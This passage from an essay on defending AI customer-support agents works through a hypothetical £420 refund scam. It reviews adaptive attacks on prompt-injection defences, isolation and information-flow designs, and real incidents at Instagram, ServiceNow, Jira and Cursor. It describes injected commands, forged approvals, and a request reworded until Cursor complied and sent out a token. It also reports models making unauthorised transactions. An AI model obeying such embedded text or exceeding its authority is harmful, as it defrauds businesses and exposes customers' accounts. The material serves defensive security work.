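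More generally, let *p*ᵢ be the success rate in scenario *i* and *p̄* the average across scenarios. If attempts are independent within each scenario, the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ cannot exceed 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ⁿ, because 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ rises more slowly as *p* increases. So 63% is a ceiling for an attacker who keeps drawing from the same stock of attacks, but one who learns from failures could exceed it, since later attempts will be better than the first.

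A retailer can't tell from a published average whether its own assistant is one of the weak ones, but an attacker can find out by sending it emails. Once an email works, the attacker can send it again until somebody notices.

The retailer can make it harder for attackers to keep trying. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, and advises organisations to log enough of the model's input, output and tool use to catch the early ones, for example by investigating failed tool calls. But when the check sits inside the assistant, a model that declines the £420 makes no tool call, so there is no failed call to investigate. The retailer would also have to record and review the assistant's refusals.

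### Attackers who study the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced and designed their attacks around it. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful material out of the model. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

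Their automated attacks all used the same loop. A program proposes some attack texts, tries them, scores the results and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. These are some of the results for defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
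|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
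| MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. These tests measured resistance to attacks that already existed.

MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one, to summarise the content. If the assistant still makes the same tool call, the content probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. Before anyone had told the automated attacker how MELON worked, it fairly often evaded the alarm by luck, with texts that triggered the call only in the first run.

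The attacks also got past combinations of classifiers. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office administration, such as a new policy or a step to complete before the requested task. A classifier strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Classifiers are easy to install, though, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

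In the contest, people succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated, even with limited information about the system. On a selected subset of scenarios, the contestants together succeeded in 100% and the search program in 69%. These results weaken a fair objection from defenders of the training approach, that these attackers had unusual advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and the search program could see each classifier's confidence score, while a stranger writing to a shop sees only the shop's reply. But an attacker targeting a refund desk also gets the feedback he most needs, because he can see whether the money arrives.

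A better objection is that the paper is a year old and vendors have changed their training since. Nasr and colleagues criticise training on fixed collections of attacks, but note that in image recognition, training did produce meaningful robustness when developers generated new attacks during the training itself, though only against attacks of that kind. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red looks much more like this method than like training on a fixed collection. We therefore cannot assume that Astra would fail 96% of the time because Meta SecAlign did. We also cannot infer from the 0.21% figure whether people who set out to break Astra would do better than GPT-Red.

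Few people working on prompt injection expect training to solve it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI thinks developers may never fully solve it. David C recommends marking untrusted text because it makes attacks harder, but he is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

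By that standard, a well-trained model may be an adequate check on a £50 refund, which the retailer can afford to lose now and then, but not on a change to an account's email address, because a customer can lose the account after one successful attack.

The retailer also needs more than resistance to injection. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases, or 4.3% when it had a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. Sol's rates were 38.0% and 7.4%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. But a refund desk also handles plenty of ambiguous instructions and similar-looking orders. Like the paired-email experiment, these results suggest that a model can exceed its authority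 without any hidden command.

### Separating the reader from the actor

The alternative is to assume that a hostile email will sometimes control the model that reads it, and to give that model little power. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The quarantined model either returns a tightly restricted answer, such as a number or a yes, or stores its answer in a named variable. The privileged model can then put the variable into a tool call without seeing its contents, and ordinary software fills in the value when the call runs.

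*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern and several related ones. In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but it cannot make the assistant delete files or write to somebody else. Code-then-execute goes further by having the model write a short program, which can call tools and send untrusted text to models without tools. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, works this way. In the simplest pattern, the action selector, the model only chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never receives their results.

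In a busy support inbox, the developer can also start a separate copy of the reader for each message, with each copy returning one restricted answer. A hostile email can then corrupt the answer about that email, but it can't affect how the assistant handles the other messages.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all of these designs on the rule that once an assistant has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. A refund is a consequential action and every refund request is untrusted text, so the rule, taken literally, forbids the retailer's assistant altogether. David C quotes a similar rule, which would also rule out refunds, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

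These rules work better for a personal assistant, whose owner says what she wants before the assistant opens her mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the choice and order of such an assistant's actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. In a support inbox they nearly always do, because the customer's email determines whether the job is a refund, a change of address or an answer about opening hours. The retailer can still use the designs if it relaxes the rule slightly, letting an email choose from a short list of actions and supply values for them, but not add actions to the list.

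### The £420 message, step by step

Suppose the retailer rebuilds its assistant in this way. The £420 email then takes the following route:

1. Before any email arrives, a developer writes the plan. The assistant will read the message, look up the order, and then either request a refund or pass the case to staff.
2. When the email arrives, the software gives it to the reader, a language model without tools.
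3. The reader fills in a form with five fields: the type of request, the order number, the amount, the card, and whether the sender claims to have a supervisor's approval. There is no field for free text.
4. Ordinary software checks the form. The type must be on the menu, the order number must have the right number of digits, the amount must be a number, and the approval field must contain yes or no.
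5. The actor, which can request refunds but never sees the email, receives the form. It shows a refund, a valid order number, £420, the new card and a yes.
6. The retailer's policy allows refunds above £50 with a supervisor's approval, so the actor requests £420 from the payment system.

When the email contains an embedded command to ignore the refund limit, the form has no field for it, and the actor cannot call a function outside the plan. The command may still take over the reader, which can then fill in the form wrongly, for example by writing 420 where the customer asked for 42, or by entering a yes when the email mentions no approval. The reader can't do anything else, even if the email is sent another 200 times.

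The version the retailer received passes through. The sender says that a supervisor approved £420, the reader accurately records the claim, and "yes" is a valid entry. The repeated-attempt calculation does not apply here because the false claim does not rely on a rare error by the model. It should work almost every time, and more reliably as readers become more accurate.

The retailer's other message, a request to change the email address on an account, has the same effect. Its form correctly lists a change of address, the account and the new address.

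Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that plan-then-execute protects the sequence of actions but not the values that go into them, and that a quarantined model can still produce whatever an attacker wants within the limits on its output. A designer could reply that the retailer's mistake was in step 6, where the actor treated the sender's claim of approval as an approval. The retailer could rename the field "sender claims approval" and tell the actor to disregard it. That would stop the £420 refund, but the actor would also refuse a customer whose refund a supervisor really had approved.

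### Tracking where a value came from

Information-flow control is a more systematic reply. The software labels every piece of data and carries the label along whenever it copies or combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this idea to AI agents through a Microsoft system called FIDES. FIDES uses one label for confidentiality (who may see the data) and another for integrity (how far the system can trust it), and the integrity label is the one that matters for the £420.

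In the simplest case a value is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a combination is only as trustworthy as its worst ingredient:

- T combined with T gives T.
- T combined with U gives U.
- U combined with U gives U.

Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. If the retailer's policy requires a trusted approval for any refund above £50, the yes from the email carries the label U, and the software blocks the refund even if the model believes the sender's story. If the labels and the policy are correct, this is a much stronger defence than one that fails 0.2% of the time. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that a strict system of this general kind stopped all of their false-data attacks.

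With simple labelling, the whole conversation becomes untrusted once untrusted text enters it, because everything the model does afterwards depends on that text. The policy then blocks the important tools. For a support assistant, this happens with the first email it opens. FIDES avoids this by storing a tool's result in a variable whenever adding it to the conversation would make the conversation less trustworthy. The planning model works with the variable's name, much as in the dual LLM pattern. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the agent cannot base further actions on the hidden content without additional secure processing.

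FIDES also lets a model inspect a variable under constrained decoding, which forces its answer into a fixed form. For example, the model might have to answer only yes or no when asked whether the email requests a refund. Such an answer leaves very little room for an embedded command, but it can still be false.

The retailer then has to decide how strict its policy should be. The order number in the form is untrusted, like the approval, because it also came from the email. A stranger therefore chose which order record the assistant sees, even if the record is genuine. If the policy requires every value to be trusted, it blocks the honest £30 refund for a broken kettle along with the £420 one. To pay any refunds, the retailer must specify which untrusted values it will accept and what checks they must pass first. For example, it might accept an order number after confirming that the sender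 placed that order. Someone who understands refunds still has to write these exceptions, though labels make them visible.

### What isolation costs

A split assistant can do less than an ordinary one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss which tasks each design rules out. An assistant that queries a database but never reads the results cannot judge whether it has answered the question. An assistant limited to requests its developer foresaw will refuse other reasonable ones. Some tasks do not divide into a plan and a set of restricted readings.

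The retailer would meet these problems fairly soon. A customer might order two kettles, receive one broken, and send the other back with her sister's parcel before asking for half the money on her card and half as store credit. An ordinary assistant could probably follow her story, but the form has room for only one amount and one card. The developers could add fields for split refunds and shared parcels, but each new field gives senders another value to falsify. They could add a notes box instead, but that would pass the sender's own words to the actor and undo much of the separation.

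Isolation also removes an advantage of checking inside the assistant, which is that the check can compare the message with the order. If a customer complains about a kettle but the order was for curtains, the actor doesn't receive the information needed to detect the mismatch. The reader could report it, but only if the developers had anticipated such mismatches and provided a field for them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they accept the loss of generality and ask which narrower agents developers can build safely now. A narrower agent suits a refund desk, because most refund requests are simple and staff can handle the rest.

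One of their case studies, which is close to the retailer's situation, concerns a furniture shop whose chatbot answers questions, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders. They reject a filter that only checks whether a message is about furniture, because a customer can put a permitted question and a forbidden one in the same message. A stricter version compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest match. They also suggest removing the customer's words before the model writes its reply. In one example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns his message into a search for current offers and then discards the message, so his arguments never reach the model that writes the quotation.

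The chatbot in this case study does only what customers could already do on the shop's website, and it can ask them to log in first. Tricking it therefore gains a customer little on his own account, and the login protects other customers' accounts. The retailer could make its assistant much safer by adopting the same limit. But the sender of the £420 email wants something that no website would give him. He bases his request on an approval that only the retailer's staff could confirm, and he is writing from a mailbox rather than a logged-in account.

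If a supervisor did approve the refund, a well-designed assistant needs to receive that approval from a source that can label it as trusted, such as the approvals log, rather than from the email. The payment system can check the same log and block the £420 refund if no approval is recorded, even when the assistant has requested it.

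## The case for drawing the boundary at the receiving system

A payment system can treat a request to refund £420 as unproven, whether it came from a language model, a tired clerk or a thief with a stolen login, and check it against the retailer's own records before any money moves. Even if a message deceives the assistant, the assistant can only submit a request. Surapani and colleagues similarly treat a tool call as only a proposal. The receiving-system view adds that the team controlling the money or the access should write the rules for judging that proposal.

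A check in the payment system works without anyone knowing how the request went wrong. An embedded command, a false claim about a supervisor and a misreading of 42 as 420 all reach that system as the same request for a £420 refund. A rule that blocks refunds above £50 without a logged approval stops all three. Developers can also test the rule thoroughly, because it is ordinary software with few inputs. If it rejects an unapproved refund of £50.01 today, it will still do so after the vendor replaces the model, whereas the retailer would have to remeasure a 0.2% attack success rate. The rule also covers requests from staff, the website and any second assistant that another team connects next year.

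The drawback is that someone has to build the check and make it compare the right things. In the best-known failure of an AI support assistant, the assistant passed on the request and the comparison behind it did not work.

### Six weeks at Instagram

Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an AI support assistant in March 2026, partly for people locked out of their accounts. Those users needed help, since a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) describes them spending weeks going back and forth with an automated ticketing system. Isaac and Tan report in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) that Meta also credits its automated agents with a 30% rise last year in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts.

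Meta called the recovery tool High Touch Support. A user who asked it for help could have a password-reset link sent to an email address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that the system should have compared the address the person supplied with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug, it sent the link to the supplied address even when the two did not match. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone.

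The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) cites a report that people on the messaging service Telegram had discussed the flaw since March. Instructions for exploiting it were circulating there openly by the end of May. The press learned of the attack on 1 June, when 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* connected it with takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

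Maine's notice lists 20,225 people affected. Meta describes its figures as an upper bound because it counted users whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. SecurityWeek points out that the real owners may have made some of those resets to get back into their own accounts.

Internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw put the number of affected accounts higher, at about 34,000, of which attackers breached 20,000. The newspaper doesn't explain the other 14,000 or so, which could be accounts for which the tool sent a link but the attacker then failed to log in. The documents also record that attackers took over more than 3,500 accounts and changed their usernames. That is a rough minimum for the number stolen, since an owner who has just recovered an account has little reason to rename it. The true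 number is therefore probably between 3,500 and 20,225.

Early reports disagreed about whether the attack worked on accounts with two-factor authentication. Engadget cited security researchers who believed it did. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published a video of the attack said it had failed on every such account. Meta's letter supports the hackers' claim, and they had no obvious reason to understate what their method could do, so the researchers were probably mistaken. Meta's total can't settle the question because it excludes accounts with two-factor authentication.

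If the hackers and Meta are right, the first check failed, and a second check at the login page stopped the attack only for people who had turned it on. The second check required something that neither the assistant nor the attacker could supply.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it found the problem and cancelled the reset links the faulty path had produced. It required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix how the tool compared email addresses before relaunching it, and began reviewing similar recovery processes across its apps. None of these repairs involved the language model. The internal documents show that Meta paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, but left its other AI support products running.

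According to Maine's notice, Meta told users on 19 June, almost three weeks after the discovery. Meta reported the incident to state attorneys general and said it was notifying regulators. As of early October 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a penalty, and no lawsuit over the incident appears to be public.

### Prompt injection or a missing comparison

Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) cites experts who classify the attack as prompt injection. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, quoted in the same article, instead blamed the architecture, in which the model could take privileged actions "without privileged access controls". Meta says the tool itself "functioned as intended" and the bug was in a separate code path.

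Meta has an interest in that explanation. In the same week as its letter, it was introducing a customer-service agent to sell to other businesses, and a faulty comparison is less embarrassing for such a product than a model that can be easily tricked. The letter contains no code or logs that outsiders could check. It also differs from the hackers' video. According to Krebs on Security, the video shows the assistant linking a new email address to the account and sending a one-time code there. Meta mentions only a reset link sent to an address that was not on the account. If the assistant could add addresses on request, it had more power than the letter suggests.

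Even so, Meta's explanation fits the public evidence better than prompt injection does. The attackers asked a recovery tool to recover an account and lied about whose it was. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had to override the model's instructions. A model that perfectly resisted embedded commands could still have passed the request on. A working comparison of email addresses would have blocked the link even if the attackers had fully controlled the model. The diagnosis matters because a company that believes it has suffered a prompt injection may buy a filter for embedded commands, and a request to send a link to "my" email address contains none to detect.

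"Functioned as intended" is a weaker defence than it sounds. Hardy's compiler also functioned as intended when it overwrote the billing file. Meta chose to let an assistant take email addresses from strangers and pass them to a password-reset function, so the security of an account depended on checking that the address matched the one on file. A single test request using an address that wasn't on the account would have exposed the bug. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* recalls that Meta promised at launch to test its AI systems rigorously for bias, consistency and accuracy. An assistant's answers can score well on all three while the system behind it sends reset links to anyone.

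### What an authenticated email proves

The retailer's assistant works by email, so the retailer has to know which customer is writing before it can compare a request with that customer's record. Email offers some proof of origin, but less than people tend to assume.

A message carries at least two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address during delivery, and they return undeliverable mail to it. The reader sees the From address, which is part of the message itself, and the original email standards let the sender write anything there. Three later standards deal with forgery:

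- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework)** lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The recipient's server looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the delivering server is on the list. SPF doesn't examine the From address.
- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail)** adds a cryptographic signature, which the recipient's server verifies with a key that the signing domain publishes. A valid signature shows that this domain took responsibility for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The signing domain can differ from the one in the From address.
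- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance)** connects the other two to what the reader sees. It requires the domain in the From address to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a preference for what should happen to mail that fails: nothing, quarantine or rejection.

If a message from anna@example.com passes all three tests, the retailer knows that it came through a system that example.com authorised. The retailer still has to trust example.com to stop one user from writing as another, and it can't tell whether the message came from Anna or from someone who stole her password. A thief can also register his own domain and pass all three tests without faking anything. None of the tests checks whether the content is true, so the sender of the £420 email could pass them all and still be lying about the supervisor.

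Software can lose even this limited proof between the mail server and the customer's account. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, looked for such gaps in AI support agents and presented the results at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026. In a few weekends, the work earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that some of the agents accepted a forged From address without checking it.

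Other systems did check the sender, but the mail software authenticated one address while the assistant used a different one to find the account. The attacker passed the check with his own address, and the assistant then opened someone else's account and could even send him the reply. In another case, two programs interpreted a single address differently, with a similar result. Nobody had made sure that the programs agreed on which address was the sender's. DMARC is meant to enforce this kind of agreement, but it helps only if the account lookup uses the address that DMARC checked.

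A properly authenticated email may not express a person's wishes, because mail systems also sign automatic messages. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an assistant could mistake such a message for an instruction from its customer.

Another of their findings closely resembles the £420 email. Replies usually quote earlier messages, and some support software displays the quoted parts as separate messages from whoever supposedly wrote them. In the researchers' example, the attacker invented the whole exchange, including a reply in which the company's support team approved a refund. The software displayed that reply as genuine, and the assistant accepted it as internal approval for $4,200. Email authentication doesn't help here, because a valid DKIM signature would only confirm that the invented approval had arrived as the attacker wrote it.

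The article doesn't name the companies or report how many agents withstood the same attempts, so it is evidence that these gaps exist but not of how common they are.

Attacks through support inboxes predate language models. In 2017 De Ceukelaire published one that he called the Ticket Trick. Some online services accepted anyone who could read mail at a company's address as a member of that company, and some help desks turned mail sent to the company's support address into tickets that outside customers could read. Each practice was tolerable alone, but an outsider could combine them to pass as a member of the company. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire compare the Ticket Trick with one of their new findings, in which a support inbox receives login codes from outside services and the assistant reading the inbox discloses one. The simplest precaution is to register no accounts under the support address.

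For ordinary customer mail, the retailer can authenticate the sender once, when the message arrives, and match the sender to a customer number. The payment system should receive that number from the mail software rather than from the model. Replies should go to the address on the customer's record, even if the email gives a different return address. Only the approvals log should count as evidence of an approval.

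### An email address accepted as a login

ServiceNow, whose software runs internal help desks for many large companies, had a similar problem at the entry point to its AI agents. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni reported it in October 2025. The public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-12420, and Costello named it BodySnatcher.

Willing (2026) explains the failure in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*. ServiceNow lets outside programs such as Slack pass employees' messages to its chatbot. Each connection is authenticated with a secret, and the software can then link the sender to a ServiceNow account. For its new AI agents, ServiceNow shipped connections with the same secret for every customer. The linking step trusted any request that carried the secret and identified the user by email address alone. An outsider who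 had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator without a password or a second factor.

One of the built-in AI agents could create records in any table of the database. Even without prompt injection, it could act for a supposed administrator, create a new user and give that user full control.

This case is evidence that moving the check to the receiving system is not enough by itself. ServiceNow's software checked permissions before it ran the agent, but it checked those of the administrator whose address the outsider had supplied. A rule such as "administrators may create users" gives no protection if the system can't tell who is an administrator. The retailer's cap per customer would likewise give no protection if the assistant could choose the customer number.

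ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after Costello's report by replacing the credentials and removing the agent he had used in his demonstration. In January 2026 it said it knew of no attack on a customer. Costello calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet discovered, though readers may want to discount this slightly because his employer sells protection against such flaws. He recommends requiring a second factor at the linking step, which he says would have stopped the attack, as well as an approval process for new agents and switching off agents unused for 90 days. An agent that can write to every table is a risk even when the linking step works, because whoever exploits the next identity failure will have all of the agent's access.

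### Checks for a refund

A payment system can judge a refund request almost entirely from facts that the sender didn't supply. Suppose the retailer keeps its limit of £50 per refund and adds a limit of £100 per customer per month, with an exception to both for refunds in the approvals log. The £420 email then fares as follows:

| Check | What the payment system compares | Result for the £420 email |
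|---|---|---|
| The order exists | The order number with the authenticated customer's orders | Passes if the sender placed the order |
| Original payment method | The requested card with the card that paid | Fails |
| Single cap | £420 with £50, unless the log contains an approval | Fails without a log entry |
| Cumulative cap | This month's refunds to the customer plus £420 with £100, with the same exception | Fails without a log entry |
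| No double payment | Earlier refunds on the order plus £420 with the price paid | Depends on the order |

The rule that refunds go only to the original payment method probably gives the most protection for the least inconvenience. Under it, a stranger who impersonates a customer can only get the money returned to that customer. Honest customers whose bank has replaced their card seldom need an exception, because the bank can usually credit a refund on the old card to their account. The retailer could therefore remove the card from the assistant's refund function and have the payment system look it up, so that an email couldn't get the assistant to change it. Refunds involving closed bank accounts or returned gifts need a different destination, and staff can handle those.

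The cumulative cap stops a sender from collecting the £420 in nine instalments, because it would allow the first two payments of £50 and block the third. An attacker with many customer accounts could still collect £100 from each, so the retailer also needs a daily limit on everything the assistant pays. A limit of £3,000 would reduce the most the retailer could lose in a day from £10,000 to that amount. But an attacker could then use up the allowance early and leave honest customers with nothing for the rest of the day, so requests beyond the limit should go to staff. The system should also alert somebody when the limit is reached, since this may be the first sign of an attack.

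Double payment often happens without any dishonesty. A customer might ask for £40 back for a kettle by email and by web chat within the same minute. Two copies of the assistant each request £40, and the payment system checks both requests before it has recorded either refund, so it approves both and pays £80. To prevent this, the system must check the balance and record the refund as one indivisible step, so that the second request waits for the first. The assistant may also repeat a call because the first reply was slow. If each refund request has a unique identifier that any repeat reuses, the payment system can detect the repeat and ignore it. The refund total for each order should include replacements, store credit and payments that the customer's bank has already reversed, or she could receive the same £40 from two departments.

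If the log does contain an approval, the retailer refunds the £420 to the original card, provided the order cost at least that much. These checks don't stop a customer from falsely claiming that a £30 kettle arrived broken, because the retailer has no record that contradicts her. The retailer can ask for the kettle back, which costs postage and annoys honest customers, or it can accept some false claims, up to £100 a month per customer.

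### Checks for a change of access

The retailer's other message, the request for a new email address on an account, has no equivalent of the original card, because the sender is asking to change the destination itself. Proof that the request is genuine has to come through something the account already has, such as its existing email address, password or recorded phone number.

The usual first step is to send a notice to the existing address, but this is weak protection on its own. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, wrote on X that she had received several reset requests and that somebody had changed her password without her knowledge, according to Reuters. The Obama White House account had been dormant since 2017, so nobody may have been watching for warnings. The retailer should therefore wait for a reply from the old address before making the change. An honest customer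 who still uses that address can confirm within a minute.

However, many people ask for a change because they have lost access to the old address, and a strict rule locks them out. The retailer could let them log in and confirm with a code sent to their phone. For a customer who can't do that, it could hold the change for seven days, send notices to every contact on record, and keep store credit and saved cards locked for a while afterwards. A week is a long time to wait for access to a shopping account, but it gives the owner several chances to object before a thief could get in.

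The security of a code sent to a phone or mailbox depends on the limit on wrong guesses. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found an agent that counted attempts per typed address rather than per account, so a user could get more guesses by spelling the same address differently. They also warn that a company's phone line and chat assistant may keep separate counts. The limit should apply to the account and count guesses made through every channel.

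Inside a company, the owner of a resource can approve access to it, and the owner is often not the requester's manager. Suppose an employee emails the IT help desk to ask for the payroll folder and says her manager has agreed. Even if he has, the payroll team owns the folder and has to approve the request. The identity system should look up the owner in its own records and ask that owner for approval, because a name or phone number in the email could lead back to the sender. Likewise, the customer owns her account with the retailer, so the confirmation has to go to contact details she gave the retailer earlier.

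Access should also expire. A contractor might get access to a folder for 30 days, after which the system removes the permission unless the owner renews it. Reset links should work only once and only for a short time. Expiry can't retrieve what somebody has already copied, but it limits how long an unnoticed mistake leaves access open.

### Rules written for clerks

Many of the rules in payment and identity systems date from a time when a person typed in every request. The systems didn't need to check much because the clerk did. A clerk could notice that a caller didn't sound like the account holder, or that the same man had called three times that morning, and might ask a colleague about it. If an assistant replaces the clerk and the system behind it stays the same, those checks disappear, and their loss may go unnoticed because they were never written down.

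This is a good objection to reusing old rules, and the Instagram case supports it. A clerk might well have hesitated before sending a reset link for a former president's White House account to an address she had never seen. The objection is weaker against checking at the receiving system in general, because the retailer can write new rules. It could start by asking its experienced staff what makes them suspicious. Some of the signs they name, such as repeated requests or a recent change of address, are easy to check for in software.

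Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that attackers have also long talked human support staff into handing over other people's accounts. Machines don't necessarily notice less than people. According to *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety allegedly linked to* (2026), a page from the human-rights organisation BHRRC, Meta said in March that its AI could prevent takeovers by connecting signs that might each look harmless to a human reviewer: a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to a profile. Attackers then changed the passwords and usernames of thousands of accounts. If the system raised an alarm, it didn't end the attack before 31 May.

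It would have been much simpler, and might have worked better, to count password resets sent to an address that had never belonged to the account. That number should have been zero, so an alert on it would have gone off on the first day. The total number of resets would have been less revealing. Spread evenly over 44 days, 20,225 accounts come to about 460 a day, and Instagram is so large that 460 extra resets could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary ones.

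Rules will not catch every odd request. A complaint about a kettle may quote an order for curtains and still pass every check on the order, the card and the amount. The retailer should therefore let the assistant hold back requests that the payment system would have allowed, but never secure a payment that the system's rules forbid. An attacker who manipulates the assistant then gains only what the rules would have allowed anyway. Honest customers with unusual requests will wait longer, usually with a ticket in a staff queue, and the assistant will often copy their words into those tickets.

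## How tickets carry an outsider's text into trusted systems

When the retailer's assistant opens a ticket for the £420 refund instead of requesting the refund directly, the evidence of where the request came from, including the From address and the SPF, DKIM and DMARC results, stays in the email. The ticket's only record of origin is the author field, where the ticketing system enters the account that created the ticket, here the assistant's service account. The text below describes a returned order, a replaced card and a supervisor's approval, with no sign that a stranger supplied these details.

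Provenance is the record of where a piece of text or a value came from. The retailer loses it here without any attack or malfunction. The author field correctly shows that the software's service account created the ticket, but the payments team needs to know who vouches for the £420.

The retailer may have let the assistant read strangers' mail because it can do little harm. That reasoning doesn't extend to the programs that read the ticket afterwards. The payments team might have its own assistant, which works through new tickets each morning and can issue refunds. A developer might ask a coding tool to investigate a ticket about a faulty checkout page. If *m* is a message, D is any program that reads it or a copy of it, and Priv(D) is the set of actions D has permission to perform, the most that *m* could bring about is:

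Reach(*m*) = ⋃ Priv(D), over every such D

An outsider's message can do at most what the programs that read the ticket are able to do, and some of those programs will not follow its instructions. A check at the inbox limits only the first program. The potential harm grows whenever another team connects a more powerful tool to the ticketing system, even if the inbox assistant stays the same. If the ticket quotes the email, it also includes any embedded command that the inbox assistant ignored, and the next model may be more likely to follow it.

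### Tests on three ticketing systems

Jira Service Management, a help-desk product from the software company Atlassian, lets a company's customers submit tickets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Atlassian launched a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. A month later, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) described a test in which an outsider submitted a ticket containing an embedded command. A support engineer then used an AI assistant to process the ticket. The assistant had the engineer's permissions, so it could read internal data that the outsider could not. It wrote some of that data into the ticket, where the outsider could see it.

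The engineer was authorized to read the internal data and to write on the ticket. A company that gives her both permissions assumes that only she will decide to combine them. Waizel and colleagues, who work for the security company Cato Networks, give no success rate. They advise blocking or flagging an assistant's attempts to create or edit records, and Cato's own product can do both.

Zenity, another security company, tested a longer route. Many companies connect Zendesk, their customer support software, to Jira, where their developers track work, so a customer's email can become a Jira ticket without anyone reading it. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reports that Zenity found hundreds of email systems that open Jira tickets automatically. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a test in which a developer asked Cursor, an AI code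 editor, to handle such a ticket. Cursor followed the outsider's instructions, found an access token in the project's files and sent it out.

Cursor had refused the first, blunter request and complied only after Zenity reworded it. Zenity also assumed that the developer had switched on auto-run, which lets Cursor use its tools without asking. Zenity says this setting is common because approving every tool call is exhausting. A second test targeted cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the developer's computer, and several attempts failed before one worked. Zenity had switched auto-run off for this test as a precaution, so Cursor stopped before sending anything.

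Cursor's makers called the problem "a known issue" and advised users to connect only to servers that access trusted content. In *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, Willison considers this advice difficult to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. To follow it, a developer would also have to know that her company's Jira contains emails from strangers.

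In a similar test, Zenity got the assistant in Salesforce, a system for managing customer records, to change the email addresses on every support case. This was like the request for a new address in the retailer's second message, but applied to all customers at once. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it fixed the flaw in July 2025.

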